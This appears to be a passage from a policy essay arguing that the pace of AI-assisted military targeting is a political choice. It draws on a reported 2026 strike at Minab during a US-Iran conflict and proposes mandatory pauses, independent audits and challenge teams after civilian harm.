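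Regulators have two practical advantages over states that sign a treaty. They can inspect a firm's records, and a firm loses little from a delay that also applies to all its competitors. States can sometimes slow down without either advantage, because a state loses little by slowing down alone when the extra speed gains it nothing. O'Connor reports that Cooper told the White House in July 2026 that American forces had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran. Four months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success. The war weakens the claim that no army can risk checking its targets more slowly, though it doesn't show that slower strikes would have done better.

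The United States changed its procedures without waiting for Iran to do the same. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that American commanders tightened their targeting rules after Minab and used AI more to verify intelligence. An automatic comparison with recent images might have caught the mistake at Minab without causing delay, but it would not by itself give an officer more time to decide whether an attack was justified.

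Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* argues that the pace of AI-assisted war is a political choice, and recommends compulsory delays for especially risky decisions and independent teams to challenge the machine's advice. Amoroso and colleagues likewise propose systems that slow down when a person must make a grave judgement. They would also specify who is responsible at each stage and train officers to doubt the machine as well as operate it.

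An army could also adopt a version of the trading pause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Under such a rule, a strike like the one on Minab could automatically stop attacks on other sites listed as military in the same database until someone had checked them against recent images. Attacks on missiles in flight could continue. An enemy might invent casualties to trigger the pause, so someone would have to confirm the first reports quickly. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the flash crash, but a pause in attacks would come too late for the first victims.
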